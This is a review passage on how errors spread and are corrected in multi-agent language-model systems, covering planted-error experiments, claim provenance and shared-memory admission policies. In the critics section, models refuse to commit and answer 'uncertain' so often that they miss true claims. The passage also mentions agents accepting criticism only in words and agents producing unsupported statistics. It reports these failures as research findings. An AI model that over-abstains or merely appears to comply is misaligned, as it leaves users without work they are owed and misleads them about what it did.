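A system that looks only for contradictions could therefore have detected at most about 70 per cent of these errors when they occurred. The limit on correcting them is lower, since the last row includes cases where the contradicting agent was also wrong, and the published figures do not separate those cases. The 70 per cent limit applies only to comparing claims, because an agent that had not mentioned a point might still have spotted the error if asked to check. The figure also depends entirely on the critic models' labels, although *ExComm* averages the results of three of them.

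The figure for fully shared errors can be low even for copies of one model, because these are intermediate steps in long tasks, where agents take different paths, and an error counted as shared only if all four agents made it. If two agents had the same misconception but a third disagreed, the case would fall into the last row.

*ExComm* puts this observation into practice. After each step, a separate module collects the agents' claims, lists the contradictions and tries to settle them with tools such as a Python program. It sends each correction only to the agents involved. A second module compares the agents' plans and redirects any that are too similar. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the complete system averaged 46.2 per cent on the two sets of tasks, against 39.8 per cent for a vote among four agents that never communicated and 41.0 per cent for an adapted form of debate. Agents recovered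 from 38.7 per cent of their errors, up from 18.5 per cent when they worked alone but well below the 70 per cent that contradictions could have exposed.

Tests of the separate parts suggest that the corrections were not the main cause of the improvement. On AIME 2024, the module that settles contradictions raised the recovery rate only from 32.6 to 33.6 per cent, and adding the module that keeps plans different raised it to 50.6 per cent. On the hardest GAIA questions, the same two steps raised the rate from 9.7 to 13.3 per cent and then to 25.6 per cent. A correction may do little for an agent whose whole approach is unsuitable, and agents that follow different approaches also produce more contradictions to examine.

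The same tests compared binding corrections, where the module overwrote an agent's claim, with optional ones, where it added the correction beside the original claim and left the agent to decide. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 68.3 per cent with binding corrections and 71.4 per cent with optional ones. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the difference is about one problem, which is too small to show which form is better. In one case where the optional form helped, the module confused two units and wrongly changed a valid calculation, but the agents still had their own working, recognised the mistake and answered correctly.

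### Critics that will not commit themselves

Reviewers of scientific claims can also fail by refusing to decide. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from 2026, tested five language models in a procedure where agents propose, criticise and try to refute claims. The tasks covered biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. The aim was to lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. In many conditions, the models instead answered "uncertain" so often that they missed true claims.

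A hypothetical example of 100 claims, 40 true and 60 false, illustrates how these two kinds of failure are related.

| Reviewer | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False discovery rate | True claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 32 | 18 | 18 of 50, or 36% | 8 of 40 |
| Cautious critic | 10 | 2 | 2 of 12, or 17% | 30 of 40 |
| Always "uncertain" | 0 | 0 | undefined | 40 of 40 |
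| Accepts almost everything | 39 | 57 | 57 of 96, or 59% | 1 of 40 |

The cautious critic halves the false discovery rate but fails to accept most of the true claims. The critic that always abstains accepts nothing, so its false discovery rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). This happened in many conditions of the benchmark. Reporting only the false discovery rate could make a useless reviewer look like an improvement.

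Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious under the procedure, whereas GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 75 per cent. A reviewer that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the set, so this figure depends heavily on how many false claims the designers included. Repeatedly refining their own work raised the false discovery rate for every model. In a working research system, an "uncertain" verdict need not be a failure if it leads to further testing of the claim rather than rejection.

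### How human reviewers respond to AI feedback

People also ignore much of the feedback they receive. The largest experiment on this took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 peer reviews to receive private feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system read the paper and the review, then suggested how the reviewer might make vague comments more specific, correct misunderstandings or remove unprofessional remarks, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

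Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. The first figure excludes 3,521 reviews in the half selected for feedback that received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Counting all of these as unrevised lowers the rate for the selected half to 22.4 per cent, so the effect is at least 13 percentage points. However, the control group received no message, and a plain reminder to reread the review might have produced some of the same revisions.

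Thakkar and colleagues used a language model to check which of nearly 70,000 suggestions reviewers had incorporated into their revised reviews, and found that they had incorporated 17.7 per cent. Reviewers who received fewer suggestions tended to adopt a larger share of them. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs. But they saw only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions, so the result does not apply to all revisions.

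The effect on the rest of the process was small. Authors' replies were 6 per cent longer when the system had selected the review for feedback. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3 per cent, against 30.8 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial also provides little evidence about how people respond to being told they are wrong. The system could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and quoted the passage that proved it, so it rarely did. Most of its suggestions were requests for more detail.

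### Binding criticism and the cost of false objections

The low uptake of criticism in Yang and colleagues' chain is an argument for giving criticism more force. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) takes this furthest, proposing that a result should count as incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. The agent that produces an analysis would also look for other explanations and run checks that should refute the conclusion if it is false. Part of the argument is that scientists have long known such checks are desirable but did not always have the resources to run them, and agents make both the checks and plausible false findings much easier to produce. This is a proposal and not evidence that the standard works.

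False objections also do harm, and how much depends on how many claims are wrong to begin with. Nearly two-thirds of the answers that the chain's reviewer examined were wrong, which helped it reach a precision of 86 per cent. If only 10 per cent had been wrong, a reviewer with the same recall and the same tendency to object to right answers would have been justified in only about 27 per cent of its objections. An author that acted on all of them would mostly be changing right answers.

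When valid results are rare, a reviewer can have high precision and still discard a large share of them. Suppose 5 of 1,000 candidate discoveries are valid and the same reviewer can veto any candidate. More than 99 per cent of its vetoes would be justified, but it would discard about one of the five valid discoveries on average. With three such reviewers, each judging independently and able to veto, more than half of the valid discoveries would be lost. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates in systems that depend on human experts, where discarding a valid result may lose an important discovery but passing on too many invalid ones uses up the experts' limited time.

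A rule can require an agent to test an objection to its claim without requiring it to accept the objection. In the example of the leaked test, the training agent would have to search its web pages for the test questions before anyone could rely on the 4 points. If the search found nothing, there would be better evidence for the claim, and checking the false objection would have used only a little computing time. The rule has to require a result that others can inspect, because the acknowledgement experiment shows how easily an agent can comply in words alone. Sometimes the critic can supply the test. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model build simple rivals to 36 published deep-learning methods, and in 12 cases the typical rival scored at least as well as the published method.

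Many objections are hard to test. For example, a critic may doubt that a benchmark measures the right ability, or that a finding will hold in another population. Forcing the author to give way in such cases would make the critic's judgement final without making it better informed. It is safer to keep the objection attached to the claim, as *ExComm* does with its corrections, so that an agent that later obtains the missing evidence can see what it bears on.

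## Experiments that plant an error or trace one through a system

An error that no critic catches can pass into the work of every agent that reads it. To measure how far such an error spreads, researchers put one false statement into one agent's output and leave the rest of the system unchanged. They then count how many later agents repeat the statement or rely on it, and check whether the final answer changes.

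The final answer may be wrong for other reasons, so the experiment also needs matching runs without the false statement. If a team gets 70 of 100 questions right in ordinary runs and 55 right with the planted error, the error lowered the number of correct answers by 15, and the other 30 failures would probably have happened anyway. Counting how often agents repeat the statement can give a misleading measure of its influence, because an agent may quote it only to reject it, or may rely on it without mentioning it, for example by taking data from the wrong place.

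### How an agent's position changes the damage

Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers, who never write to each other. In each round, an agent that reads a false statement has a 50 per cent chance of adopting it, and no agent ever drops it. If the coordinator starts with the false statement, each worker has a 50 per cent chance of holding it after one round and a 75 per cent chance after two. On average, three of the five agents hold it after the first round and four after the second. If one worker starts with it instead, the coordinator has to adopt it before it can reach the other three workers, and the averages are 1.5 and 2.5 agents.

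In a chain of five agents that each act once, an error in the first agent's output reaches about two agents on average, including the first. It has a 6 per cent chance of reaching the fifth agent, which writes the final answer. An error that starts with the fifth agent reaches no other agent but always appears in the final answer. Researchers therefore have to measure both how far an error spreads and how it affects the final answer.

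### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, turned this kind of arithmetic into a general model. They draw the system as a graph in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads the first one's output. The chance that agent i holds the false claim changes from s_i to s_i′ in one round:

s_i′ = (1 − δ)s_i + (1 − s_i)(1 − Π(1 − βs_j))

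Here β is the chance that a message containing the claim persuades its reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim between rounds. The product Π covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. In the coordinator example, β = 0.5 and δ = 0. Each message gives the claim another chance to spread. Unlike agents in an information cascade, these agents do not reason about what earlier agents knew.

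Xie and colleagues derive an early warning sign from this formula. While few agents hold the claim, it should spread if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, a measure of how strongly messages circulate within it. The spectral radius is 0 for a one-way chain, 2 for a coordinator with four workers and 4 for five agents that all read one another. If agents drop the claim 10 per cent of the time (δ = 0.1), it should spread in the coordinator's group when β is above 5 per cent, and among the five agents that all read one another when β is above 2.5 per cent.

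The criterion cannot predict spread in a one-way chain, because ρ is 0 there. Yet in Xie and colleagues' own test of a chain, 92 per cent of the agents ended up repeating the planted text. The criterion can also predict spread when little occurs. In one team with strong protection against errors, it was still met, but only 4 per cent of agents had adopted the claim by the end. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor.

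The model closely matched the average spread of the planted text in teams of five agents over five rounds. But the text was a meaningless codeword, so the agents had no reason to doubt it, and each fit adjusted two numbers to match only four points on a curve. In recorded runs with meaningful false claims, the model typically differed from the observed spread by about 17 percentage points.

### Spread in real software frameworks

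Xie and colleagues also planted an outdated but plausible notice about a data source in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent had adopted the error by the end, and in the sixth, 89 per cent had. Some teams included a reviewer, but the error still spread. However, the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which language models learn to follow, so the experiment partly measured instruction-following.

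In the two frameworks with a coordinator, the infection rate depended heavily on which agent introduced the error. The rate was 100 per cent in both frameworks when the error started with the coordinator, but only 16 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other when it started with a worker. This difference is in the same direction as in the hand calculation but much larger, perhaps because the coordinators often ignored the worker or did not call on it.

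Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, an average of 1.0 round of faulty work had built up, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. This measure counts only what happened before the intervention, so it shows that a late correction has more work to undo, but not that agents resist it more.

### Recording where each claim came from

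To contain errors, Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims, records the source of each claim and the claims it depends on, and compares new claims with those it has already confirmed. It sends contradicted claims back to the agent that made them for correction, and either checks uncertain claims or passes them on with a warning label. The fast version checks no uncertain claims, the balanced version checks those from influential agents, and the strict version checks them all.

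| Protection | Final products free of the planted claim | Tokens per usable, error-free product |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim records, fast version | 89% | 21,227 |
| Claim records, balanced version | 93% | 30,844 |
| Claim records, strict version | 94% | 57,610 |

The fast version does nearly as well as the strict one at about a third of the cost. This suggests most of the benefit comes from comparing claims with those already confirmed and labelling the rest, rather than from further checks. But Xie and colleagues did not test the system without its record of ancestry, so how much that record contributes is unknown.

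In one test, the strict version could not block or return claims. Only 3 per cent of final products were then free of the error, compared with 2 per cent with no protection, although the system used almost five times as many tokens. Identifying a faulty claim had little effect when nothing forced a response, as with criticism that an author can ignore.

The method also works only if something contradicts the claim. In the leaked-test example, the record might contain nothing that conflicts with the 4 points, and rerunning the code would confirm them. Knowing which data the claim came from would still help, because an agent that found the leak could then identify every later result that relied on the leaked data.

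### Predicting the damage from local measurements

Xie and colleagues use one number for the chance that a message persuades its reader. That number doesn't distinguish a reader that stays correct because it rejected the error from one that never received it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with a method called REPA, which compares runs of the same question with and without a planted error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

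For example, a planted error might change a researcher agent's notes by 0.8. A writer agent receives a summary of these notes, so its input changes by only 0.4, and its output changes by 0.1. The summary halves the change, and the writer reduces what remains to a quarter. A designer who knew only the overall reduction, from 0.8 to 0.1, could not tell whether the summary or the writer had removed most of the error.

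REPA estimates these two effects for every agent, multiplies them along each route to the final output and adds the results. If a second route, through a fact-checker, contributed another 0.05, the predicted change in the output would be 0.15. The full method tracks factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance separately, and accounts for one kind turning into another.

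Yu and colleagues tested REPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a limited number of rounds, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. They compared the predicted and measured strength of the response to errors in each condition. The rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts all conditions in the right order, averaged 0.84 for REPA, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted one and ignores the steps between them.

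REPA's advantage was much smaller when predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten settings (seven subjects, such as photosynthesis and DNA, and three sets of multi-document questions), the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. For photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 even though the predicted size was off by 0.39 on average. The method may therefore help a designer choose the less vulnerable of two workflows, but it can't reliably predict how much an error will change the result.

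The scoring may also have made the predictions look better than they were, because the model that scored the changes received information about the planted error. It was instructed not to treat this information as evidence, but the information could still have influenced the scores both inside the workflow and at its end.

### One faulty agent or a faulty source for all

Yu and colleagues also compared giving an error to one agent with giving it to every agent that read the shared input. Depending on the model, average accuracy over the six workflows fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when they all did. In one mesh, the shared error reduced accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent.

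Yu and colleagues found that a single faulty agent caused a small loss of correct answers, whereas Xie and colleagues saw almost all agents adopt a notice. Access to independent evidence could explain much of the difference. The other agents in the study by Yu and colleagues still had accurate documents, while those in the study by Xie and colleagues may have had no way to check the notice. The two studies also used different models, tasks and kinds of error.

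The result also shows why the choice of planted error matters. In the leaked-test example, researchers could give one agent the false statement that accuracy rose by 4 points to see whether the others copy it, or put the test questions into the shared training data to see whether any agent notices a fault in material they all use. A team might do well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

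### What "17 times more errors" means

Kim and colleagues did not plant errors. Their amplification factors are estimates of extra work, not of wrong answers, relative to a single agent, which is set to 1. The factor is 17.2 for teams without communication and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

The study also defines a simpler ratio, the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. The last column below shows this ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

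| Layout | Factor for extra work | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| No communication | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Open discussion | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and discussion | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Teams without communication failed 18 per cent more often than a single agent, and the other layouts failed about as often as a single agent. These ratios are a little lower than the range of 1.1 to 1.3 that Kim and colleagues give. A failure ratio of 17.2 would have been impossible here, because a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the tasks and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

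The two measures are easy to confuse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, where the team splits a task into independent parts and fails if any error survives. If four agents each make an error 10 per cent of the time, the team fails 34 per cent of the time, a ratio of 3.4. If a coordinator catches 70 per cent of the errors, the ratio falls to about 1.1. This ratio can never exceed the number of agents. The paper cites the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 in support, but they measure something else.

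The factor for extra work is also hard to interpret. It is highest in teams without communication, yet Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in these teams, because they have nothing to coordinate. In their statistical model of performance, the factor had no significant effect of its own once the model accounted for the teams' other features.

The counts of particular faults are more informative. Agents left out information they had established earlier at a rate of 16 to 25 per cent in the baseline, 24 per cent in teams without communication, 11 per cent in open discussion and 8 per cent under a coordinator. Contradictions followed a similar pattern. But coordination failures were more common when a coordinator was combined with discussion (12 per cent) than under a coordinator alone (2 per cent). A coordinator's checks may therefore remove some kinds of error, even though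 they did not increase the average share of tasks completed.

### Tracing natural errors to their source

Researchers can also start with a mistake in a finished product and work backwards. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* for three openly available "deep research" systems, in which agents search the web, summarise what they find and write a report with citations. A coordinator in each system assembles the final report.

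The tracing method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations do not support. A language model checks whether the agent that wrote the sentence had support for it in its input and carried over the right citations. If either is false, the method attributes the error to that agent and stops. Otherwise, it finds the passages that the agent relied on, moves to the agent that wrote them and repeats the check.

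| System | Report errors traced to the coordinator | Error rate of the coordinator | Highest error rate of another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | 30.9% | 70.8% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | 16.8% | 61.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | 92.5% | 50.0% |

The error rates are for a sample of each agent's sentences that needed citations. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the coordinator made fewer mistakes than most of the other agents but was the source of most errors in the final report. One reason is that the coordinator writes the final report, which leaves out much of the other agents' output.

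The tracing rule probably also increases the coordinator's share of the errors. Suppose a researcher agent invents a statistic and attaches a citation to it, and the coordinator copies the statistic but drops the citation. The method attributes the error to the coordinator for the missing citation and stops before it reaches the invention. When Hirsch and colleagues instructed AI-Q's coordinator not to use uncited information, its share of the errors fell from 84.7 to 77.0 per cent and the researcher's rose from 14.8 to 23.0 per cent. This could be because fewer faults at the last stage hid earlier ones, or because the coordinator made fewer mistakes.

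This study counts a true sentence without a citation as an error, but not a false sentence copied accurately from an unreliable website. Citation problems made up about 70 per cent of the errors that began with AI-Q's coordinator and 99 per cent of those that began with MS-Agent's coordinator, which sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95 per cent of report errors were unsupported content, often a precise statistic that the cited source did not contain.

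The results come from only 20 research questions per system. In a check of 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method and human annotators chose the same label for 76 per cent. They agreed on the location of the supporting passages for 75 per cent of the relevant sentences. Errors in locating passages can accumulate when a trace passes through several agents. If each step were right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a two-step trace would be right only 56 per cent of the time.

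The diagnosis did suggest some simple fixes. Telling AI-Q's coordinator to avoid uncited information, or giving it the original passages instead of the researcher's notes, raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65 to 70 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the true gains may be smaller.

To find the source of a fault, Yu and colleagues switched off one agent's normal function, then estimated how much of each agent's decline came from the agents before it. This identified the faulty agent 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when they simply picked the agent that had changed most. But a disabled agent produces a visible gap, which is easier to recognise than a plausible false claim. The method also needs a healthy run for comparison, which may not exist when an error arises naturally.

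### Planted and natural errors compared

Researchers who plant an error know what is false and where it started, and they can repeat the experiment with the error in a different place. But they also choose the wording, and testing only one wording can make a system look much safer or more vulnerable than another wording would. When Xie and colleagues stated false claims plainly, few reached the final product in most settings. More credible versions reached it in at least 76 per cent of runs in five of the six frameworks. When agents reviewed their own messages, 73 to 100 per cent of final products were free of the plain claims, but at most 19 per cent were free of the credible ones.

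Natural errors may be harder for agents to notice than many planted ones. A model tends to make mistakes that it would judge plausible, and a copy of it may judge them plausible too. The text around a natural error usually fits it because the same agent wrote both, while a planted error may clash with the rest of the message. But an agent sometimes expresses doubt about a point it got wrong, and a planted error usually comes without that warning.

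Studying natural errors also shows which mistakes a system makes in practice, but researchers can count only those they detect. A misconception shared by the agents and the judging model would not appear in the results. Researchers could combine the two approaches by restarting the system several times from the point of a verified mistake in an earlier run, keeping the mistake in half of the restarts and correcting it in the other half. This would preserve the agents' own wording and allow a fair comparison, but only for mistakes that someone has already found.

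## Experiments on what agents store in shared memory and reuse

In most of the experiments above, an error mattered only until the team finished its task, but a false claim in a shared memory can outlast both the task and the team. Agents usually receive a message while following the discussion, so they also see the replies and can ask questions. They may lack that context when they find a stored claim later, while searching the memory for another purpose. For example, the training agent might have written "New data adds 4 points, but nobody has checked it for test questions". If the memory keeps only the first half, later agents see the figure without knowing that anyone doubted it.

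### How one source becomes three confirmations

Suppose the training agent stores its claim that the web pages add 4 points. The writing agent reads this entry and stores "Web data improves answers to science questions". The planning agent reads the write-up and stores "Web data has proved useful and deserves a larger share of the budget". A newcomer who searches the memory finds three differently worded entries by three agents, but all three are based on one score table.

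If the newcomer starts with even odds and multiplies them by four for each of the three entries, it reaches 64 to 1, or 98 per cent. Counting the evidence once gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Provenance links would prevent this mistake because the newcomer could trace the third entry to the second and the second to the first.

The record of an entry's ancestry has to include data and tests as well as links to earlier claims. If another agent reruns both models on the leaked test and stores its own 4-point result, its entry depends on no earlier entry, but it uses the same web pages and the same test.

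### A benchmark on admission to shared memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested how different admission policies handle copied claims. In each run, six agents sharing one memory worked for six rounds. They received fictional source texts, such as a notice about the new head of a county board, read the memory and proposed one-sentence claims. The policy could admit each claim, request more evidence, leave the claim with its author or abstain. Other agents could see only admitted claims. At the end, another copy of the model answered a question using only the memory.

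There were four kinds of scenario:

- One agent received a fact, and in half the cases a second agent received independent support for it.
- Two agents received contradictory facts, and an official document confirmed one of them two rounds later.
- One text supplied background that agents needed to understand a later one.
- One agent received two sources for the same claim, and the second was either independent or a copy of the first.

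Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations of these scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. Because they had written the sources, they knew which ones descended from others. To score ancestry, they merged sources that shared a parent or derived from one another, then counted the remaining groups. The policies did not see the ancestry and had to rely on the sources' wording, type and citations.

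The study compared eight policies for admitting claims. One admitted every claim, and another admitted none. The majority vote admitted a claim if a cited source supported it and nothing visible contradicted it. A language-model judge decided case by case. The source-type rule admitted claims that had recent support from an official source and no contradiction. The two-source rule grouped sources with nearly identical wording and required support from two separate groups. The last two policies also discounted suspected copies. They made the same decisions as the two-source rule with three models and similar decisions with Claude.

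| Policy (range over four models) | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False final answers | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language-model judge | 32–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Two-source rule | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |

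The share of true claims admitted exaggerates how much information a policy loses, because agents often proposed the same fact repeatedly and refusing repeats loses nothing. The final answers show the tradeoff more clearly. The source-type rule removed most of the false answers and a modest number of correct ones. The two-source rule allowed more false answers and lost most of the correct ones.

The two-source rule probably did so badly because agents tended to cite only the source they had received. In the first three kinds of scenario, it admitted no true claims, even where two agents held separate sources for the same fact. All its right answers came from configurations in which one agent had both sources. A rule that pooled evidence from several agents might admit more true claims.

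The source-type rule depended on the labels that Li and colleagues had given the sources. With every model, all the false claims it admitted came from the ten configurations in which they had labelled a false copy as an official register document. In practice, the rule would be only as reliable as the official documents and the labels.

Refusing most false claims does little to reduce false answers if one still gets through. With Llama, the majority vote refused 89 per cent of false claims, mostly repeats without a citation. But 45 per cent of final answers were still false, compared with 47 per cent under the policy that admitted everything. Merging duplicates also had little effect. Mem0, a published memory system, merged 86 per cent of Llama's admitted claims into existing entries, and 41 per cent of final answers were still false. With Qwen, false answers rose from 45 to 51 per cent.

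When the memory held one false entry and no true one, the model that answered the final question repeated the false entry in 98 per cent of 553 cases. Its instructions described the memory as "vetted beliefs" and told it to use nothing else, so this figure partly reflects how closely the model followed instructions. When the memory also held a true entry, the model gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of 160 cases and named both answers in another 29 per cent. Keeping a contradicting claim visible may protect agents that read the memory later, although all of these cases came from the scenarios with contradictory facts.

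Better detection of copies would solve only part of the problem, because it can't show whether the original evidence is right. The two-source rule refused every word-for-word copy but admitted 29 of 40 false claims backed by a reworded copy. Li and colleagues then gave the rule the true ancestry of every source, which no real policy would have. With that information, it refused all the copies but still admitted a false claim with independent support in 19 of 20 runs, about as often as a true one (18 of 20).

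Agents also repeated much of what they read. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude agents from reading the memory under the policy that admitted everything, proposed claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, while false ones stayed at about 0.5. Reading the memory produced more agreement but hardly any new errors. The study did not test whether this agreement helps false claims get past policies that count support.

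All these scenarios are fictional, so the results show how the policies behave in them, not how often such failures occur in working teams. A separate part of the benchmark had 400 test cases with sources from public fact-checking collections. Simple statistical classifiers trained on similar cases chose the designers' preferred action about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the best hand-written rule. The classifiers may have found useful patterns that the rules ignore, but they learned to apply the designers' standard, which requires two independent sources, rather than to judge whether claims are true.

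### A stored record of evidence

A memory can also hold the evidence behind a conclusion. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested whether such a record helps a single agent check scientific claims. They took 718 claims, such as that one protein directly activates another, from five expert databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. They used the curators' records to class 403 as supported and 315 as refuted. An agent had to search the literature and reach the same verdict. It could answer "uncertain", but this did not count as agreement.

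Their agent, ProClaim, works recursively, starting each round from the record that previous rounds built. It searches for papers, extracts relevant facts and labels each as for, against or neutral. It saves the facts in a file outside the model's working text, with links to their source papers. A small trained program, the judge, then estimates whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, the agent uses the file to choose its next search, for up to four rounds.

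ProClaim agreed with the databases on 73 per cent of claims, compared with 68 per cent for both Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents with the same search tools. Judging by the figures for each database, its whole lead came from the 187 claims about astronomy and nuclear physics. On the 531 biology claims, all three agents scored 77 or 78 per cent.

Part of ProClaim's lead came from answering "uncertain" less often. On nuclear physics claims, it did so 36 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for Claude Code. ProClaim's score of 52 per cent was the highest of any system on these claims, but 77 of the 85 were classed as supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 91 per cent.

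To measure what the stored file contributed, Ai and colleagues compared ProClaim with two other agents on a sample of 200 claims. ProClaim scored 77 per cent. An agent that kept extracted facts in its working text scored 63 per cent, and one that kept the papers themselves there scored 60 per cent. Neither of these agents had a judge, though. When ProClaim's judge always told it to continue, leaving ProClaim to decide when to stop, its score fell to about 69 per cent. The file may therefore account for less than half of the 14-point gap between ProClaim and the agent with extracted facts, and the judge's advice on when to stop may account for the rest.

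The form of the stored evidence also affected how well a model judged claims. Ai and colleagues gave a model all the evidence ProClaim had found for each claim and asked for a verdict in one step. The model scored 77 per cent with the extracted facts, 70 per cent with the full papers where available and 65 per cent with the abstracts.

Only one agent read and wrote each file, so the experiment does not show what happens when agents share a record. It also does not test for double counting. In one of the biology databases, a claim counted as supported if at least five papers agreed on it, so five papers based on a single experiment could be enough.

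### What a reusable record needs

A later agent can test a stored claim only if the record contains enough material. In the leaked-test example, a full record would look like this:

| Part of the record | Content in the example | Use to a later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Right answers rose from 710 to 750 | States exactly what to test |
| Scope | One model, one 1,000-question test | Prevents a wider claim about science in general |
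| Code | The training and scoring programs | Allows a rerun and a search for bugs |
| Data | Exact versions of the web pages and the test | Allows a search for overlap |
| Environment | Software versions, hardware and random seeds | Helps explain why a rerun gives a different result |
| Logs | Each model's answer to every question | Show that the gain lies in 80 questions |
| Failed attempts | Other batches of data that brought no gain | Show whether the 4 points were the best of many tries |
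| Links | The earlier claims and files it relies on | Prevent double counting and allow tracing |
| Status | Untested, confirmed, disputed or withdrawn | Shows whether others may rely on it now |

Ordinary papers often omit details needed to reproduce their results. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, compared 23 machine-learning papers with 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4 per cent of these requirements. Missing training settings made up about a quarter of the gaps.

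Records of failed attempts save time but can also narrow an agent's search. Liu and colleagues gave agents five open-ended machine-learning tasks. One agent had a paper-style account of an existing solution and its code, while another had a structured record that also listed earlier agents' failures. The agent with the failure records made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. On one of these, the agent without the records tried an unsuccessful method at 19 minutes, abandoned it, and tried it again at 350 minutes.

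On one of the two remaining tasks, the agent with the records kept to a design recommended in them, while the agent without them found a better design that the records did not include. On the other, the agent with the records worked through the listed alternatives, while the other agent refined a single design. With an older, weaker model, the agent with the records did better on both tasks. Five tasks are too few to establish a rule, but records may be most useful to agents that would not have found better ideas themselves.

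### Withdrawing a claim and flagging its descendants

Suppose the memory contains five entries when an agent discovers the leak. The right-hand column shows what should happen to each of them.

| Entry | Depends on | After the withdrawal of A |
|---|---|---|
| A. Web pages add 4 points | Web pages, old test | Withdrawn |
| B. Textbooks add 2 points | Textbooks, old test | Stands if the textbooks contain no test questions |
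| C. Web pages help more than textbooks | A and B | Flagged, then withdrawn |
| D. The next model should train on web pages | C | Flagged, then reopened |
| E. Retraining takes six hours | Log of the training run | Stands |

The agent first changes the status of A to "withdrawn" and attaches the list of 80 leaked questions and the result of the fresh test as evidence. The text of A stays in the memory so that nobody unknowingly repeats the experiment. A program then flags C, which names A as a basis, then D, which names C, and continues until it finds no more such entries. It also checks entries that used the leaked web pages or the old test, even if they do not cite A.

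A flagged claim needs checking but may still be true. C might hold if it had a second, sound source. Here the fresh test shows no gain from the web pages, so C is rejected and the planning agent has to reconsider D. Entry E came from the same training run as A, but the leak did not affect how long the run took.

This procedure works only if agents declare what they rely on. If they declare each link 80 per cent of the time, the program reaches a claim three links away only 51 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues told their agents to name any stored entry that a claim rested on, but Qwen's agents named none in 78 proposals. A log of everything each agent has read could fill the gaps, much as the program that records the ancestry of messages does during a discussion. But agents read many entries they never use, so the log would also produce many unnecessary flags.

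Li and colleagues' memory allowed policies to contest, demote or replace entries in every round, but none of the compared policies did so. All 1,695 false entries they admitted therefore stayed in memory, and the benchmark provides no evidence on how well withdrawing entries would work.

### Proposed formats for research records

Liu and colleagues propose a format called the agent-native research artifact, a folder with four linked parts: the claims and reasoning, the code and its settings, a history of attempts that includes dead ends, and the raw results. Each claim comes with a list of the experiments that support it and the findings that would refute it.

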